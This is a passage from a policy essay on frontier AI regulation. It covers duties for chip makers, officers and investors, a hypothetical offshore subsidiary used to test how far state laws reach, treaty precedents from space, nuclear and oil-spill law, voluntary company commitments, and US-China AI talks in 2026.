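California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on developers alone. Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had called for American providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend that approach to American customers, and warned that without similar rules elsewhere, developers might move their work to countries with less oversight.

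### Chip makers

Chip makers pass the tests of number and money better than any other actor. Nvidia and TSMC dominate the supply of advanced chips, and neither could rebuild its business in a new country quickly. But chip makers fail the tests of control and information once they deliver the chips. Nvidia might know, for example, that it sold 20,000 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia, but not whether those chips are now used to train a frontier model or to recommend videos.

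A chip maker's duties should concern the sale. It can check who the buyer is, refuse suspicious orders and report large deliveries, so that officials know where frontier training is possible. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way of verifying their location. That would help against smuggling but would not reveal whether a developer had tested its model. Duties on new sales would also take years to cover most of the world's computing, since existing chips stay in use. Heim and colleagues regard compute providers as the more precise tool because they can cut off one customer or one job, whereas a chip maker can't take back a chip after selling it.

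### Officers and investors

A fine on a very rich company may not frighten the people who decide whether to release a model, but the prospect of prison probably would. American law already uses this approach for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one risk up to 20 years in prison.

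Congress could require a developer's chief executive to certify its safety reports in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Illinois takes a milder approach by requiring the yearly audit to assess whether the developer has given senior staff responsibility for its safety duties and the power to carry them out.

Personal liability works best for lies and concealment, where an officer knows the facts. It works badly for honest mistakes about what a new model might do, because careful people might refuse the job or avoid putting their doubts in writing. It should add to the company's liability rather than replace it, since no officer could pay for a disaster and a company might let a junior officer take the blame.

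The law should generally not place duties on investors, because most can't inspect a model or stop its release. The only exception should be investors who control the company, as Anthropic's founders jointly do on ordinary matters. New York and Illinois require privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. For listed companies, New York requires only the names of owners with at least 50%, so the state would learn little from this filing about Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic.

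### A subsidiary in the Gulf

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has $3 billion in yearly revenue and spends $2 billion on AI development. It sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. The subsidiary has no revenue, rents computing power from an Emirati company and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The parent then sells the model in Europe, but not in the United States, and nobody works on it in New York or Illinois.

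| Design of the law | Does it bind the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for training on American soil | No | The training happens in Abu Dhabi |
| Duty only on the company that carries out the training | Only the subsidiary | It has no American assets for a court to seize |
| California's SB 53 | Probably | The parent arguably "initiated" the training, and its office gives Californian courts a link |
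| New York's and Illinois's acts | No | Nobody develops, deploys or operates the model in either state |
| Duty on any American group that spends over $1 billion on AI | Yes | The parent controls the subsidiary |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The parent sells the model in the EU, and its training compute is 20 times the threshold |
| Duty on American compute providers | No | The provider is Emirati; an American operator would be covered |
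| Conditions on exports of American chips | Indirectly | The data centre could lose its supply, but only for breaking the terms of its licence |
| Duty on the parent's officers to certify all the group's models | Yes | They work in San Francisco |

SB 53's affiliate rule adds the parent's revenue to the subsidiary's, which makes the subsidiary a large developer, but it doesn't expressly make the parent responsible for what the subsidiary fails to do. A prosecutor would have to show that the parent itself initiated the training, which should be easy if the parent paid for it and chose the design. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would help a prosecutor if the parent later offered the model to New Yorkers. A federal law could remove the doubt by making a parent responsible for every company it controls.

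The developer could also try to reduce the fine it might face in Europe by making the subsidiary the official seller. The parent could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $90 million. A subsidiary with no turnover would face at most the fixed alternative of €15 million, unless the Commission persuaded the courts to count the whole group's turnover. The rules would still apply, and the Commission could order the model off the market.

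A genuine sale would be harder for an American law to deal with. If the parent sold 60% of the subsidiary to a Gulf investment fund and gave up control, the two companies would no longer be affiliates, and the American spending rule would cover the parent's own work but not the subsidiary's training runs. Congress could extend the law to anyone who commissions a frontier training run or acquires the resulting weights. Even without that addition, few developers would make such a sale to avoid an audit, because the parent would have to give the fund most of the subsidiary's profits and the final say over its model.

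## Which states must an agreement include, and how would it bind companies?

A national law has little effect on a foreign company that trains a dangerous model abroad and sells nothing in the country. Governments can close that gap only by agreeing with one another.

A treaty normally binds the states that join it, and each state then has to make its own companies comply. In the United States, the president signs the treaty and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. Congress often has to pass a separate law too, because many treaties do not change domestic law by themselves, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). If Congress does not pass that law, the United States breaks the treaty, but American courts cannot enforce it against a company such as OpenAI. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can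 usually abandon it without a vote too.

### Treaties on space, nuclear material and oil spills

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space as well as for what its government does. Private activity needs "authorization and continuing supervision" by the "appropriate" state. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must also pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault.

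These duties give governments a reason to control their companies wherever they operate. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four satellites because it thought they were too small to track. Swarm launched them from India the next month. It later paid a $900,000 penalty, because the regulator had power over the company as well as launches from American soil.

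A similar article for AI would make the United States responsible for a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi. But the treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. If an AI agreement copied this wording, the American and British governments could each leave the supervision of Google DeepMind to the other. The treaty also has no inspectors to check how well a state supervises its companies, so a lenient government might face no consequences until something went wrong, and paying for the damage afterwards would be a poor remedy for a pandemic.

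The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material into bombs. The standard safeguards agreement covers activities on a state's territory or "under its control anywhere". Power companies record their uranium and plutonium, the state reports the totals, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. The IAEA aims to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

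In an AI version of nuclear safeguards, inspectors would count chips and also check which large jobs ran on them, since a count alone would not show what the chips were computing. They would have to concentrate on the hardware because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's membership rules would suit AI even less. The United States and China are recognised nuclear powers, so they accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. An AI treaty with the same rule would exempt the two countries that have nearly all the frontier developers from mandatory inspections.

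The oil pollution conventions come closest to binding companies directly. Governments adopted the first in 1969, after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and replaced it in 1992. A tanker's owner is liable for pollution damage without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must carry insurance. Victims can sue in their own country's courts and claim directly from the insurer. Member states must require proof of insurance from every large tanker that uses their ports, including those registered in states that never joined.

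For AI, member states could make developers liable for certain harms and bar uninsured models from their markets. A developer could not escape this duty by moving, because it would apply wherever the developer entered a member state's market. But officials cannot turn away weights that are free to download the way a port can turn away a ship. Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them.

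Compulsory insurance could work for ordinary accidents, but it would not be enough for a catastrophe. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, insurance under the convention and a fund financed by oil importers provided about €172 million. Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. Governments would therefore still need rules to prevent the worst accidents.

### Which states have to join?

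Which states an agreement must include depends on what it covers. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas, partly by whether companies could escape national rules by moving. It finds strong benefits from international rules on compute providers, model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. One plausible reason is that only a few governments control the chips.

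| Role | Main states | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Home states of frontier developers | United States and China; also France and, for part of Google, Britain | License developers, inspect them and punish officers |
| States in the chip supply chain | United States (design), Taiwan (manufacture), the Netherlands and Japan (machines), South Korea (memory) | Withhold chips from outsiders |
| Host states of large data centres | The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and others | Admit inspectors and shut sites down |
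| Large markets | United States, EU, China, India, Japan | Refuse models that break the rules |

A rule that developers must test models before selling them could work with just the United States, the EU and China, because few developers could afford to lose all three markets. A limit on training would need more members, since a developer could train a model without selling it. The smallest useful group is probably the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Not all host states would have to sign, because members could require them to admit inspectors as a condition of buying chips.

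The United States cannot simply sign an agreement on its allies' behalf. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing that export controls were his country's own decision and that Congress should not pass a bill tightening limits on chipmaking equipment for China.

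China claims Taiwan and would object to its signing an agreement as a state. The IAEA's approach could avoid this problem. The agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member.

Governments may also fear that their companies will lose business if they join before other countries do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addressed this by taking effect only after at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. An AI agreement could take effect only once its members had, say, 90% of the world's capacity to make advanced chips.

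### Where could a developer still go?

Suppose only the United States and China agreed that their developers would not train a model with more than 10^26 operations until officials had tested the previous one. Of the eight developers compared at the start, only Mistral would be outside the agreement. But a developer might then train in the Gulf. G42 and Humain may each buy 35,000 advanced chips, and even if these were no faster than H100s, either company could use them to complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three months.

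The two governments could cover their own companies' foreign subsidiaries by copying the phrase "under its control anywhere" from the nuclear agreements. They would find it harder to stop a new company that former employees founded in Abu Dhabi with Emirati money. They could refuse it new chips, but would need the Emirati government's help to stop it from using the chips already there.

An agreement between the United States and its allies would leave developers with fewer places to relocate. Its members would control nearly all the supply of advanced chips, and few American developers would want to move to China. But the agreement would not bind Chinese developers, so a rule that delayed the members' companies by more than their lead of roughly seven months could put China ahead.

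In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology from theft, diversion and hostile actors. They plan a working group on subjects including AI safety, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in the chip supply chain, are not among them. The declaration aims to keep technology from rivals, not to restrain the signatories' own developers. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed, exclusive "small circles" in AI.

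A near-universal agreement would leave companies the fewest places to relocate, but it would take longer to negotiate and might require less of its members. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Governments also weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

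A few holdouts could benefit greatly from a near-universal agreement. If only one rich country with plenty of electricity stayed outside, it would attract the developers that wanted to escape the agreement's rules, much as lenient ship registries attracted shipowners. Members would still need to control chip sales to that country, however many other states had signed.

### Certified states and a draft treaty

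One proposal starts with a smaller group and gives other countries a commercial reason to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. Each state would pass laws that met a minimum standard and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. Certified states could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and stop selling those states specialised chips.

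Aviation already has a similar system. The US aviation regulator judges whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. Even well-run airlines had to wait for their government to improve its supervision. An AI developer in an uncertified country would likewise have a reason to press for better supervision or leave. In the relocation condition, moving to such a country would raise both lost sales (S) and the cost of inputs (I).

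The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and most goods may soon involve AI. A ban limited to AI services and large models would be more practical. Certification would also put little pressure on the United States or China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, so a state could meet the standard while its armed forces built something more dangerous.

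Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, want much stricter limits. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a registered site that inspectors could monitor.

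Nobody could easily break the draft's training ban with an unregistered cluster, because 16 H100s, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a developer would not be allowed to train even that 2024 model again. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it allows members to take increasingly severe measures against a country that defies the limits.

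A developer would have almost nowhere to relocate if the coalition controlled the chips. But 16 H100s cost only about half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and ordinary businesses. If researchers found ways to train powerful models with much less computing, governments would have to lower the limits further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

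Limits like these also depend on exact definitions. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons "in orbit". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Soviet Union built missiles that would leave orbit before completing a full circle, without breaking the ban. A developer barred from training a larger model might similarly give an existing one more time to reason about each question.

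### Choosing where to negotiate

Governments can negotiate through the United Nations, in smaller clubs or directly with each other, and can switch if they dislike how the talks are going. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping. It is the diplomatic counterpart of regulatory arbitrage. Rich countries once moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to what became the World Trade Organization, despite protests from poorer countries.

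Changing forums can also revive a blocked negotiation. When talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban negotiated the Ottawa Treaty separately, and campaigners have threatened to do the same for autonomous weapons. But the largest military powers stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty. An AI agreement without the countries where the developers are based would achieve much less than that treaty did, because it would not cover the main source of danger.

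Companies also choose which forums to take part in. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. A single strong organisation would make it harder for companies to pick and choose, but it would also give lobbyists a single target. Having many forums favours governments and companies that can afford to send people to every meeting.

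Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central organisation could be worse than none, because it might block better attempts. They don't recommend one structure for everything, but they see promise in "critical mass" agreements, in which the states that matter most for one problem settle it first. For training limits, the chip supply chain makes it fairly clear which states those are.

### When companies sign

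Companies can make promises without waiting for a treaty. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 from the Emirates, Mistral, Samsung and the main American developers, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

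The results were mixed. In March 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. The other eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed had not published one, and xAI had published only a draft. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

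Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, and each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's position that it will slow down only if the whole industry does is also hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise to stop.

The earlier promises that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 give a better idea of how well such pledges work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 companies an average score of about 50% overall and 17% on the security of model weights. The scores were based only on public information, so a company with excellent security would score badly if it published nothing about it. Even so, governments couldn't verify from public records that the companies had kept their promises.

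Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which run much of the industry's computing and had signed at Seoul, did not. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. After two months, it is too early to tell whether the audits will be thorough.

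A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for misleading customers by breaking their own privacy policies, and it might do the same to a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit. A listed company such as Anthropic could also face claims from investors if it lied to them about its safety work.

Companies could go further by signing a contract. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed an accord with trade unions on factory safety. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case. Developers could sign a similar contract with an independent safety body. It would bind only the developers that signed it, and they would need legal advice first because competitors that agree to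 delay products may break antitrust law.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but have not agreed on any duties for developers. Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held a first round in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the round.

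At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The United States promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it in November.

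Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments then set their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place.

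Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed never to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

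Even an incident channel between the American and Chinese presidents would depend on what each country requires of its AI companies. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Washington could quickly assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, but only if it knew about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). As of late 2026, California requires such reports from frontier developers, but Congress has passed no equivalent federal law.

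### Doubts about a stronger agreement

Several analysts doubt that these talks will lead to much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believes that China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

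Verification is easier for large training sites than for anything else. At the ratio of power to chips that Humain plans for its newest chips, 100,000 of them would use about 330 megawatts, and a site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or a power company. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, and an inspector who could see that might also learn trade or military secrets that each government would hesitate to show the other. The agreement on military AI has a more basic problem, because neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement's wording might also allow a human to approve every recommendation in two seconds.

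Distrust by itself doesn't rule out a treaty. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into missile bases, because neither would take the other's word. But each side could count those missiles, and neither sold them for profit. AI models earn money, and the American and Chinese governments both expect them to decide future wars. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, and Bessent said afterwards that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

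The Trump administration also opposes slowing AI down on principle. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, although he also said people had to be careful with it. He can accept an incident channel without contradicting himself, because it doesn't slow any developer, but accepting a limit on training would be a reversal. A later president who wanted such a limit in a treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support the treaty even if every Democrat did.
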